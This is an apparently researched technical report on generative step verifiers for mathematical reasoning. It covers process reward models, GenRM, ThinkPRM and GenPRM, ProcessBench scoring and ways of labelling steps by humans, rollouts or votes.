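# Generative step verifiers: language models that check reasoning by writing critiques

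## From step scores to written checks

A generative step verifier is a language model that checks another model's reasoning by writing a critique of each step and then giving a verdict. Developers use verifiers, also called reward models, to pick the best of several answers from a model or to reward good answers during training. Earlier verifiers of reasoning returned only numbers. From about 2024, researchers began to build verifiers that write, hoping the checks would be more accurate and people could read them. These goals are separate, so a written critique might help people oversee AI systems, or it might mainly raise the accuracy of the models being checked.

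On a hard problem, a language model usually writes out reasoning steps before it answers, as Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*. These steps form the reasoning chain, and the boundaries between them are a matter of convention. Most work on mathematics splits the text at blank lines, but models place blank lines unevenly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore used a model in *ProcessBench* to re-divide each solution into paragraphs that each held one complete piece of reasoning.

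A chain of reasoning can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a grader who looks only at the answer will give it full marks. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid, since it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step. They collected solutions from twelve open models to problems of rising difficulty, and asked annotators with a doctoral-level background in mathematics to mark the first wrong step in each. The rate was 3.5% for grade-school word problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two Olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Annotators also counted missing justifications as errors, so not all of the marked steps are false statements. The researchers dropped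 about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed on them. The models date from 2024 and the exact rates will have changed since, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the sample.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

An outcome scorer, usually called an outcome reward model (ORM), takes a problem and a whole solution and returns the probability that the final answer is right. A step scorer, usually called a process reward model (PRM), takes the problem and the solution so far and returns the probability that the latest step is correct. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), these probabilities are p = ORM(q, x) and pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ), where q is the problem, x is the solution and xₜ is step t.

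Outcome labels are easy to produce wherever an answer key exists, since a program can compare the answers. Unlike step labels, they don't show where a failed solution went wrong, so the scorer has to learn to locate errors from many examples.

OpenAI compared the two in a 2023 study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, conference version 2024). Human labelers marked each step of solutions to MATH problems, written by a model built on GPT-4, as positive, neutral or negative. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. The researchers deliberately showed them solutions that the current step scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the scorer must have misjudged at least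 one step in each. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The team compared the scorers using best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The natural baseline is self-consistency, or majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. Self-consistency needs no verifier, so a verifier improves accuracy only if it beats this baseline.

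On 500 held-out MATH problems, with up to 1,860 solutions to each, the step scorer picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome scorer and 69.6% for self-consistency. The step scorer's lead grew with the number of solutions. However, the outcome scorer had been trained on a different set of solutions, roughly ten times larger, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained small models on identical solutions and changed only the kind of label, using their large step scorer in place of human labelers. Step labels gave better results at every size of training set. An earlier comparison on grade-school mathematics had found the two methods about equal, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to its smaller quantity of step labels. OpenAI's *Improving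 mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also claimed an alignment benefit for step labels, separate from the accuracy result.

### How a step scorer works

A step scorer starts life as an ordinary language model. Such a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. A final layer called the language-modelling head normally turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token. The builder of a step scorer usually removes this layer and fits a small classification head in its place. *DuaShepherd* (2025) has about the simplest version:

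rₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state for step t, w and b are numbers that training adjusts, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and rₜ is the step's score. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba used a slightly larger head with two layers and read each step's score at its last token. The model scores all the steps in one pass over the solution.

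Training needs a step label yₜ for each step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write as

loss = −yₜ log rₜ − (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)

averaged over the training steps. Suppose the scorer gives a step 0.9. If the label is "correct", the loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If the label is "incorrect", it is −log 0.1, about 2.3. Confident mistakes cost far more than mild doubt, and training pushes the scores towards the labels accordingly.

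Some step scorers keep the language-modelling head. The 2023 OpenAI scorer predicted a single label token after each step, and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes a scorer with two extra tokens in its vocabulary, one for a good step and one for a bad one. Although these models predict tokens, they don't explain their judgments, so this report treats them as ordinary step scorers.

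Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other common choices are the lowest score and the last one. For a four-step solution with scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90, the product is 0.31, the minimum is 0.40 and the last score is 0.90. The choice of method can change which solution is selected. The product also penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while four steps at 0.90 give 0.66, even though each step in the longer solution has a higher score.

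The best rule depends on what the training labels mean. Zhang and colleagues found that the product and the minimum suited scorers trained on labels from people or from a prompted language model, while the last score suited scorers trained on rollout labels. A rollout label comes from finishing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer is right, so it estimates the chance of success from that step. Multiplying these estimates makes little sense because each one already accounts for the earlier steps.

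The most obvious limit of this design is that step scorers give no reasons for their scores. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on verifiers that write critiques, includes a word problem about two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution overlooks "each" and charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. A trained classifier scored this solution 0.999. The classifier was an outcome scorer, but a wrong score from a step scorer would also come without an explanation that could help a reader notice the error.

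A step scorer also uses a fixed amount of compute. It makes one pass over a solution whether the step in question adds two numbers or contains a subtle gap in an inequality, and running it again returns the same score. A verifier that writes can produce a longer check, or produce several and pool their verdicts.

Conventional step scorers also need many labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one as a baseline on 712,000 labels from PRM800K. They argue that such scorers need so many partly because a scorer with a new head doesn't use the layer that the original model used to produce language. Automatic labelling has made labels cheaper, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still gives the need for step labels and the opacity of learned scorers as reasons to prefer checks by ordinary program code.

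### Three kinds of model that write

A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf language model instructed to verify a solution, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. It needs no step labels because it isn't trained for the task, and it can explain its verdicts, but it is erratic. Khalifa and colleagues tried several open reasoning models as judges and found that changing a few words of the instruction could shift the results by 3 or 4 points. Some outputs contained no usable verdict because the model had started solving the problem from scratch or had repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

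A generative step verifier is trained to write a check of each step, followed by a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". It keeps its language-modelling head because it has to generate text. The label "generative" also covers models that output verdicts without written checks. *ScalePRM* (2025), for instance, compares models that output only a yes or no on the whole solution, models that output only a verdict on every step, and models that write a rationale before each verdict. Only the last kind produces critiques. Software normally extracts the verdicts, turns them into a score and discards the text.

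A critic model is also trained, but to write critiques of an answer, often for a person who must judge that answer. It need not go step by step or end in a score. Its critique succeeds if the reader can use it. Researchers don't use these names consistently. For example, Zheng and colleagues call ordinary prompted judges "critic models" when testing models on ProcessBench.

These differences in training and readership affect what we can conclude from each model's success. A generative step verifier can succeed with a critique that no person would find helpful, as long as its verdict is right, whereas a critic model has to write critiques that help people.

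### Measuring what a verifier is worth

ProcessBench is the standard test of whether a verifier can find an error. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Only the first error counts, because the steps after it are hard to grade. For example, if step 3 wrongly sets x to 2, step 4 may be valid algebra on a false value.

The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on flawless ones. A verifier that finds the first wrong step in 60% of flawed solutions and clears 90% of flawless ones scores

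2 × 60 × 90 / (60 + 90) = 72

where the ordinary average would be 75. The gap between the two averages widens as the accuracies move apart. One scorer that Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team trained on an open set of rollout labels cleared 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions and found the error in 4% of the flawed ones. Its ordinary average would be near 50, and its ProcessBench score on that set was 7.7. A verifier that approves everything scores zero.

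This score and best-of-N measure different things, which reflect two reasons for wanting a verifier. A verifier's accuracy value is how much it raises the rate of correct answers, by selecting outputs or by supplying a training reward. Its oversight value is how much it helps people, or models they trust, find faults they would otherwise miss.

A verifier shows accuracy value when using it produces more correct answers. For selection, best-of-N with the verifier has to beat self-consistency, and it should do so at equal total compute, since the compute used for verifying could have been used to sample more solutions. For training, a model that learns from the verifier's reward has to outperform one that learns without it on problems neither has seen. Nobody needs to read a critique for either test, so a step scorer that writes no critiques can pass both.

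Measuring how much critiques help oversight requires an experiment with reviewers. One group reviews flawed work with critiques and another reviews it without them, and the experiment compares how many real faults each group finds and how many nonexistent ones it reports. A third group that sees only the verdict would help show whether the written explanation adds anything, since a competent reviewer may only need to be told that step 4 is wrong. The faults must also be ones that reviewers tend to miss without help. A model may replace the reviewers if people have good reason to trust it.

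The ProcessBench score falls between the two. Zheng and colleagues present error-finding as groundwork for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. A verifier that cannot locate errors is unlikely to help anyone else locate them. But the test involves no reviewer and grades only the step number, so a verifier can name the right step for a wrong reason and still get full credit.

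Even so, the score can separate verifiers that best-of-N cannot. Zhang and colleagues tested their scorers both ways, using N = 8 on seven sets of problems:

| Method | Correct answers, best of 8 (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, no verifier | 66.2 | – |
| 7B step scorer, rollout labels | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| 7B step scorer, labels from a prompted judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| 7B step scorer, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |
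| 72B outcome scorer | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| 72B step scorer, rollout labels filtered by a prompted judge | 69.3 | 78.3 |

(7B and 72B give the size of the underlying model in billions of parameters.) The two measures rank the smaller step scorers in opposite orders. The one-point spread in the middle column is too small to mean much, and all three scored below self-consistency, but the 16-point spread in error-finding is hard to dismiss. Best-of-N credits a scorer for choosing a solution with the right answer, even if its steps are wrong, so a strict scorer can do worse by rejecting right answers reached through faulty steps. The same team found that four publicly released step scorers gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses, so those scorers had apparently drifted into judging answers.

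The contrast is sharper between the two 72B models. They differ by 0.4 points at choosing answers, but on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the step scorer located the first wrong step 64.8% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the outcome scorer.

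## How a written check becomes a score

Picking the best of N solutions requires a number for each one, so a written critique has to be converted into a score. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual method in *Generative Verifiers*, where they call their verifier GenRM. They ask a language model a yes-or-no question about the solution and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

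### The probability of one word

In the simplest version of GenRM, the input is the problem q, the solution x, and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written I below. The score is

score = p(Yes | q, x, I)

The team trained this version on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, each followed by the right verdict, and adjusted the model to make that verdict more probable. The probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word alone. If two solutions get 0.95 and 0.55, "Yes" is the more likely word for both, but the first should rank higher in best-of-N selection.

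The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" need not add up to 1, because the model may put some weight on other tokens, such as a lower-case "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore adds up all the tokens that express each verdict and normalizes:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

With P(yes) = 0.60 and P(no) = 0.20, the score is 0.75.

GenRM is still an ordinary language model, so it can practise solving problems while it learns to check solutions. Its training loss adds the two tasks together:

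loss = L(verify) + λ L(solve)

Each L is the standard language-modelling loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens of a target text. The target is the verdict for verifying and a correct solution for solving. The number λ sets how much the solving task counts, and the team used 1/4 for grade-school mathematics. Verifiers trained with λ = 0 did worse on every task, so practice in writing correct solutions seems to help a model recognize them. Too much of this practice made the checking worse. Training on checks also improved the model's own solutions.

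When GenRM only replaced the classification head with the "Yes" token, it was about as good as the classifier or slightly better. The large gains came from having the model write before it answered.

### Writing the check first

The second version of GenRM starts from the instruction "Let's verify step by step". The model writes a critique c, and only then does it get the question:

score = p(Yes | q, x, c, I), with c sampled from the model

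The training target is a critique that ends with a verdict. The verdict is a single token in a long text, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the critique. For grade-school problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training critiques.

Because the critique is a random sample, a second run can produce a different critique and a different score, and a mistake in the critique can flip the verdict. GenRM therefore samples K critiques and averages the results:

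score = (1/K) Σᵢ p(Yes | q, x, cᵢ, I)

As K grows, this average approaches the probability of "Yes" across all the critiques the model might write. The team used K = 32 and called the method majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes.

The streaming-service problem from the previous section, where the classifier gave a wrong solution 0.999, shows the method at its best. The full question is how much a customer saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10, and the discounted pair of services. The solution's answer is $42. GenRM's critique checks the solution line by line. It accepts the first two lines, which give the prices of cable and Netflix, and rejects the third, where the solution overlooks the word "each". It then redoes the remaining lines with the right price for the pair and gets a saving of $34. The verdict is "No", and the average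 over the 32 critiques is 0.0015. A single confident "Yes" would have raised that average to at least about 0.03, so the critiques were practically unanimous.

The 32 critiques disagreed on a harder problem, which asks for the equation of a line. The solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, but the constant should be −13. The critique printed in the paper catches this error, yet the average score was 0.438. If each critique ended with a probability close to 0 or 1, about 14 of the 32 must have approved the solution. The average is still better than the classifier's 0.827, since a wrong solution should score low, but anyone who read only the printed critique would overestimate how reliably GenRM catches this error.

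In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported their main results as best-of-N accuracy, using models much weaker than current ones. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a GenRM verifier with 9 billion parameters chose one, which raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6% when choosing among 32 solutions.

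Any decent verifier would have produced much of this improvement. On abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the generator alone answered 37.9% correctly. This rose to 50% when the classifier selected the answers and to 53.5% when GenRM did, so the written critiques account for 3.5 of the 15.6 points gained. On elementary mathematics they added half a point. They helped more on MATH, where GenRM matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions to choose from, although it wrote 32 critiques of each solution.

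### From whole solutions to single steps

GenRM's critiques go step by step, but its score concerns only the final answer. A critique could mark the wrong line as faulty and still produce a good score. A step verifier needs a verdict after every step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, define the score of step t as

rₜ = p(Yes | q, x₁…xₜ, c₁…cₜ)

where cₜ is the critique of step xₜ. The earlier critiques stay in the input, so the verifier can build on them. As in GenRM, the score can be an average over several runs, and the verifier counts a step as correct if the average reaches 0.5.

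Khalifa and colleagues chose a looser format for their verifier, ThinkPRM, which they trained on 1,000 model-written checks that agreed with human step labels. ThinkPRM writes one long chain of thought about the whole solution. It discusses each step in turn and ends each discussion with a boxed label, "correct" or "incorrect", which a program can find.

The discussion can wander. In one example, the solution computes the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. Its second step is that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. ThinkPRM's critique raises a doubt about this, describes the cut, turns to another approach, then returns to the first one and rightly labels the step correct.

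To score the whole solution, Khalifa and colleagues append the question "Is the solution correct?" to the finished chain and take the normalized probability of "yes". The step labels affect this score only as part of the text the model has already written.

GenPRM has a stricter format and adds a tool. It handles one step at a time. First it analyses the step in prose, then it writes Python code to test the step. Another program runs the code and inserts the output into the text, and GenPRM gives its verdict after reading it. With fₜ for the output at step t, the score becomes

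rₜ = p(Yes | q, x₁…xₜ, c₁, f₁, …, cₜ, fₜ)

Zhao and colleagues include an example in which the result of running code leads GenPRM to reverse its written judgment. The problem is to simplify cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°, and the solution begins by replacing cos 86° with sin 2°. GenPRM's analysis accepts this step on the incorrect grounds that 86 is 90 − 2. The code then compares the two values and prints "False". GenPRM first attributes this to the method of comparison and switches to a numerical one, which also prints "False" because cos 86° is about 0.070 and sin 2° is about 0.035. Its analysis eventually corrects the subtraction to 90 − 86 = 4, concludes that the solution should have used sin 4°, and rejects the step.

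Across ProcessBench, however, the prose matters much more than the code. The team compared versions of its 7-billion-parameter verifier that wrote different things before each verdict:

| Written before the verdict | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code, run | 69.6 |
| Analysis in prose | 78.8 |
| Analysis in prose, and code, run | 80.5 |

Prose alone adds almost 19 points, and code adds less than 2 more. Some of the gain from prose comes from averaging, since every version that wrote something had eight runs per solution. In a single run, the full GenPRM scored 75.2, still 15 points above the version that wrote nothing. The small gain from code makes sense, because code tests calculations well but often can't test whether an argument has left out a case.

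Some recent formats separate the reasoning from the labels. The verifier in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reasons once about the whole solution, then lists a 0 or 1 for each step, followed by one for the solution. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to write one line per step, containing a note of at most twelve words and a score of +1, 0 or −1. Software can read that output easily, but such short notes give a person little reasoning to check.

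### Why untrained judges do poorly

A developer could also ask an off-the-shelf model for any of these formats. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with four open reasoning models on the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. In the main test, the models had to critique each solution and say whether it was correct, but not locate the error. The table gives the results for OlympiadBench as F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Random guessing scores 39.1. The figures in brackets are the percentages of unusable outputs, such as those with no verdict that a program could extract.

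| Model | Prompted judge | After training on 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) |

A model can hardly learn much mathematics from 1,000 examples, so the training more likely taught these models to stick to the task and finish it. QwQ-32B-Preview is a partial exception, since its score rose even though it produced more unusable outputs. Khalifa and colleagues found this model hard to train with their method, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

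The judges' scores depended on the wording of the instruction, but much more on what it required them to return. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 65.4 when told to look for the first wrong step before giving its verdict, but only 40.1 when it had to label every step, as a step verifier does. The lower score was barely better than guessing. The 14-billion-parameter model was steadier, with scores between 72.8 and 77.7.

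Some judges also started solving the problem instead of checking the solution. The 14-billion-parameter model, for example, was reviewing a solution about an infinite continued fraction. It correctly found that step 6 had multiplied out an equation wrongly, and it concluded that everything from there on was flawed. Instead of stopping there, it tried to calculate the fraction itself. It got √2 by algebra, which is correct, and about 2.414 by a faulty numerical estimate, then kept trying to reconcile the two. Khalifa and colleagues think this habit comes from the models' original training, which rewards them for solving problems.

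Other outputs repeated themselves in loops. While checking a sum of three values of a simple function, QwQ-32B-Preview misread the problem and then kept repeating the same objection to how the problem defined the function. Length was a fairly good sign that a check was inaccurate. The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

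A judge can also finish properly but give a verdict that doesn't reflect its critique. In reviewing a geometry solution, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that one step was "a bit hand-wavy", expressed doubts about two others, and then approved the solution "with some reservations". A program that reads only the verdict would record a "yes" without the reservations.

These failures are typical of fairly small open models from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models did much better without special training, so although training can make up for a weaker model, a strong enough model may not need it. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench as a prompted judge, while the best GenPRM, with 32 billion parameters and eight runs per solution, reached 82.6.

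### Scores near 0 and 1

Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1 even after training. They attribute this partly to language models' general overconfidence and partly to the use of "yes" and "no" tokens, whose probabilities tend to be very high or very low.

Writing the critique first probably makes the clustering worse. By the time the model reaches the verdict, it has usually stated in the critique whether the step is right, so almost any other verdict would contradict the text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges that reason before choosing among several verdicts, found that the verdict token only repeats a decision already made in the prose. The token's probability therefore shows how clearly the critique pointed to that verdict, and a model can write a confident critique even when a second attempt would reach the opposite verdict.

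Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing by having GPT-4o rate chatbot responses and checking how widely it spread its probability over the possible ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.103 when the model rated immediately and 0.039 when it explained itself first. Explaining first also often made the ratings less accurate, which is the opposite of what GenRM and GenPRM found. But the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues used prompted judges that wrote brief explanations, and most of their comparisons were about which response people prefer, where there may be no error to find.

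Clustered scores give best-of-N little to rank by. If ten of sixteen solutions score above 0.99, the choice among those ten is close to arbitrary. A longer rating scale doesn't solve this by itself. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) asked an untrained 8-billion-parameter model for ratings up to 10, and it gave almost everything a 10, whether or not the answer was right. Training spread the ratings out and brought them closer to the real rate of correct answers.

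Averaging over many critiques helps because it reflects how often the verifier's verdict changes from one critique to the next. When each probability is close to 0 or 1, the average is roughly the share of critiques that approve. But with 32 critiques and a true approval rate near one half, the standard error is still about 0.09, so scores of 0.40 and 0.45 don't reliably separate two solutions.

Another remedy is to use the probabilities of all the possible ratings. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, prompt a model to rate a piece of work on a 20-point scale and compute

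score = Σ p(v) · v

over the ratings v, then average over repeated runs and over separate criteria. Suppose the model gives one solution a 14 with probability 0.5, a 15 with probability 0.3 and a 12 with probability 0.2, and gives another a 14 with probability 0.6 and a 12 with probability 0.4. The likeliest rating is 14 for both, which is a tie, but the weighted scores are 13.9 and 13.2. Kwok and colleagues tested this on attempts by AI agents at command-line tasks, where ordinary ratings tied in 27% of comparisons. Using up to twenty rating tokens instead of only the likeliest one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

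### Errors that spread to later steps

A verifier that checks a solution's steps in order reads its own earlier verdicts before giving the next one. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked a step incorrect, it became more likely to mark the following steps incorrect, an effect they call "step label interference".

One of GenRM's critiques shows how this can happen. The solution rewrites √53 as √(49 + 4), then as √49 + √4, and finally gets 7 + 2 = 9. The first step is correct, but the second is wrong because the root of a sum is not the sum of the roots. The critique marks the first step wrong on the grounds that 53 can't be broken up in this way, then marks the second and third wrong because step 1 was incorrect. The final verdict, "No", is right, so GenRM's score doesn't suffer. But if the critique is used to label steps, it puts the first error at step 1 instead of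 step 2, and it never mentions the real mistake.

The verifier's tendency to reject a step may be set before it starts writing about that step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) examined the hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter verifier at the blank line before each new check. Shifting that state in a "strict" or "lenient" direction could correct cases where the verifier had passed a bad step or failed a good one. Because the hidden state depends on all the preceding text, including earlier verdicts, those verdicts could plausibly affect later ones through it.

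Sometimes a verifier is meant to carry an error forward. *PRISM* instructs its verifier to give −1 to any later step that depends on a wrong one. This is reasonable if the verifier traces the dependence correctly, but the labels then don't show whether a later step is valid in itself. Five steps marked wrong may contain five errors, one error, or none if the first rejection was a mistake.

The standard ProcessBench prompt for judges tells the model to stop at the first error. This suits ProcessBench, which grades only the first error, but if the model wrongly flags step 2, it never checks the rest of the solution.

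## Training the verifier, and whose judgement its labels carry

To train a step verifier, a developer usually needs to know which steps in the training solutions are correct. People can mark the steps. A program can finish the solution many times from each step and count how often the answer is right. A model can check each step repeatedly and take a vote. Or the developer can mark only whole solutions as right or wrong and hope that the verifier learns to judge steps. The further a developer moves down this list, the less any person has looked at the reasoning. That saves money, but it weakens one of the main safety arguments for supervising steps, that it trains models to reason in ways people approve of.

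### Human labels as a filter

Khalifa and colleagues needed few human labels because they used them only to choose training text. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They also discarded checks that were wrongly formatted or too long. They stopped once they had 1,000 checks, covering about 8,000 labelled steps, and trained ThinkPRM to reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this method rejection sampling fine-tuning. Training even the largest model took only about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

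The human labels constrain the verdicts in these checks but not the explanations. A check could correctly reject a step for a bad reason and still pass the filter, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious checks may remain. Still, it is hard to match every label by luck, since a check that guessed at random would match a single label half the time but eight labels only about once in 256 attempts.

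This may explain why filtering by the final answer worked badly. For comparison, the team kept any check whose verdict on the last step agreed with the correctness of the final answer, and ignored its verdicts on earlier steps. This left 128,000 checks, while the step-by-step filter left 65,000. But a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions to MATH problems than one trained on the smaller set.

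ThinkPRM, trained on 8,000 labels, judged ProcessBench solutions up to 8 points better than classifiers trained on about a hundred times as many. Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is harder. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* lists the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM at 59.1 on the standard ProcessBench score, well below the 75.2 that the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM reached in a single run. A thousand examples seem to be enough to teach a reasoning model to check solutions properly, but not to locate errors well.

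Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, also used PRM800K labels as a filter. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique one step at a time, then write a second critique that either tested the step in a different way or looked for mistakes in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the second critique of each step reached the same verdict as the human label, and merged each pair of critiques into one. In the data they kept, the first critique had passed 565 of 4,100 wrong steps, or 14%, and rejected 3% of the right ones. Some merged critiques therefore show the model correcting its own mistake. Training on about 4,500 merged critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six sets of error-finding problems from 34.1 to 54.1.

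### Labels from finishing the solution

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use rollout labels instead. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, describe a typical procedure. They take a solution up to step t, have the model finish it M times, and compute the success rate

Q̂ₜ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M

where rⱼ is 1 if completion j reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. They used M = 16. The success rate is a number between 0 and 1, and the developer still has to turn it into a label.

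The simplest rule labels a step correct if any completion succeeds. This doesn't measure whether the step helped or hurt, so Xiong and colleagues also tried rules that compare the success rate after the step with the rate before it. One uses the ratio of the two rates. Another adds the success rate to a multiple of the change in best-of-4 success. Best-of-4 success is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, or 1 − (1 − Q)⁴, where Q is the success rate. Zhao and colleagues also used a ratio rule for GenPRM, with a slightly different threshold.

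Suppose a model finds the right answer in 60% of its attempts before a step and in 30% after it. The rules disagree about this step:

| Rule | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | 0.30 is above 0 | correct |
| Ratio above 0.7 (StepWiser, 7B) | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 | incorrect |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 (GenPRM) | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 | incorrect |
| Success rate + 0.8 × change in best-of-4 success (StepWiser, 7B) | 0.30 + 0.8 × (0.76 − 0.97) = 0.13, above 0 | correct |

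The success rates alone don't show which rule is right. The step may contain an arithmetic slip that the model notices and repairs in 30% of its attempts, or it may be a valid but clumsy substitution that leads to harder algebra. A person would reject the slip and accept the substitution, but each rule gives both the same label.

The drop may be partly due to chance. With 16 completions, the two rates have standard errors of about 12 and 11 percentage points, so a fall of 30 points is less than two standard errors of the difference. Zhao and colleagues used 64 completions for problems of medium difficulty, which halves these errors, and 128 for the hardest problems. The any-success rule is especially weak on hard problems. If each completion from a correct step has a 5% chance of success, all 16 will fail 44% of the time, and the rule will label the step incorrect.

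The comparative rules did somewhat better. Xiong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge scored 53.8 on ProcessBench when trained with the any-success rule, 60.5 with the ratio rule and 61.9 with the best-of-4 rule. Their 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored between 34.8 and 36.2 with all three. For GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 73.2 with the any-success rule to 75.2 with a ratio of 0.8. When they raised the required ratio to 1.0, so that any drop in the estimated success rate marked a step as wrong, the score fell to 72.3. This makes sense, because a harmless step leaves the true success rate unchanged, and the estimate will fall below its previous value by chance about half the time.

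A false step can lead to a right answer, a more basic problem that no threshold fixes. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many steps with some successful completions were wrong. They therefore had a second model, QwQ-32B, check every step in prose and code, and discarded the whole solution if QwQ-32B's verdict on any step disagreed with the rollout label. This removed about 51% of the data. GenPRM's labels thus depend on both an answer key and QwQ-32B's verdicts, and GenPRM learned to imitate QwQ-32B's prose.

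Rollout labels also depend on how well the model finishing the solution can continue from a given step. A strong model recovers from more mistakes, so more wrong steps look harmless. A weak one may fail even after a correct step, which Zhao and colleagues warn can happen on hard problems.

Rollouts also take a lot of computing time. Labelling solutions to 40,000 problems with the 7-billion-parameter model took Xiong and colleagues about 14 days on eight graphics processors. To reduce the number of steps, they first taught the model to divide its reasoning into chunks that each serve one purpose, instead of splitting the text at blank lines. This cut the average from 9.9 steps to 6.8 without affecting accuracy on MATH problems. Training on these chunks also produced better judges. With the ratio rule, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 36.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.0 after training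 on text split at blank lines. The team did not try the method on models that reason at length before answering, whose solutions often have more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each when split at blank lines.

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between rollout labels and human ones. They trained the critic that scored 54.1 further in two ways, rewarding it for naming the right first error. It reached 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled examples and 63.5 with 14,200 rollout-labelled ones. The human-labelled set did better, but it was nearly three times as large, and the problems came from different collections. Yang and colleagues also filtered the rollout labels strictly, keeping a flawed solution only if more than half the completions succeeded from every step before the error and every completion failed from the error onwards. A step that lowered the success rate from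 60% to 30% would have disqualified the solution.

### Labels from a vote among checks

Rollouts require an answer key. *ScalePRM* labelled steps without one by having Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and taking the majority verdict on each step. For each training example, it used one of the 16 checks that matched the majority on every step. This produced about 63,000 examples from 8,000 problems with eight solutions each.

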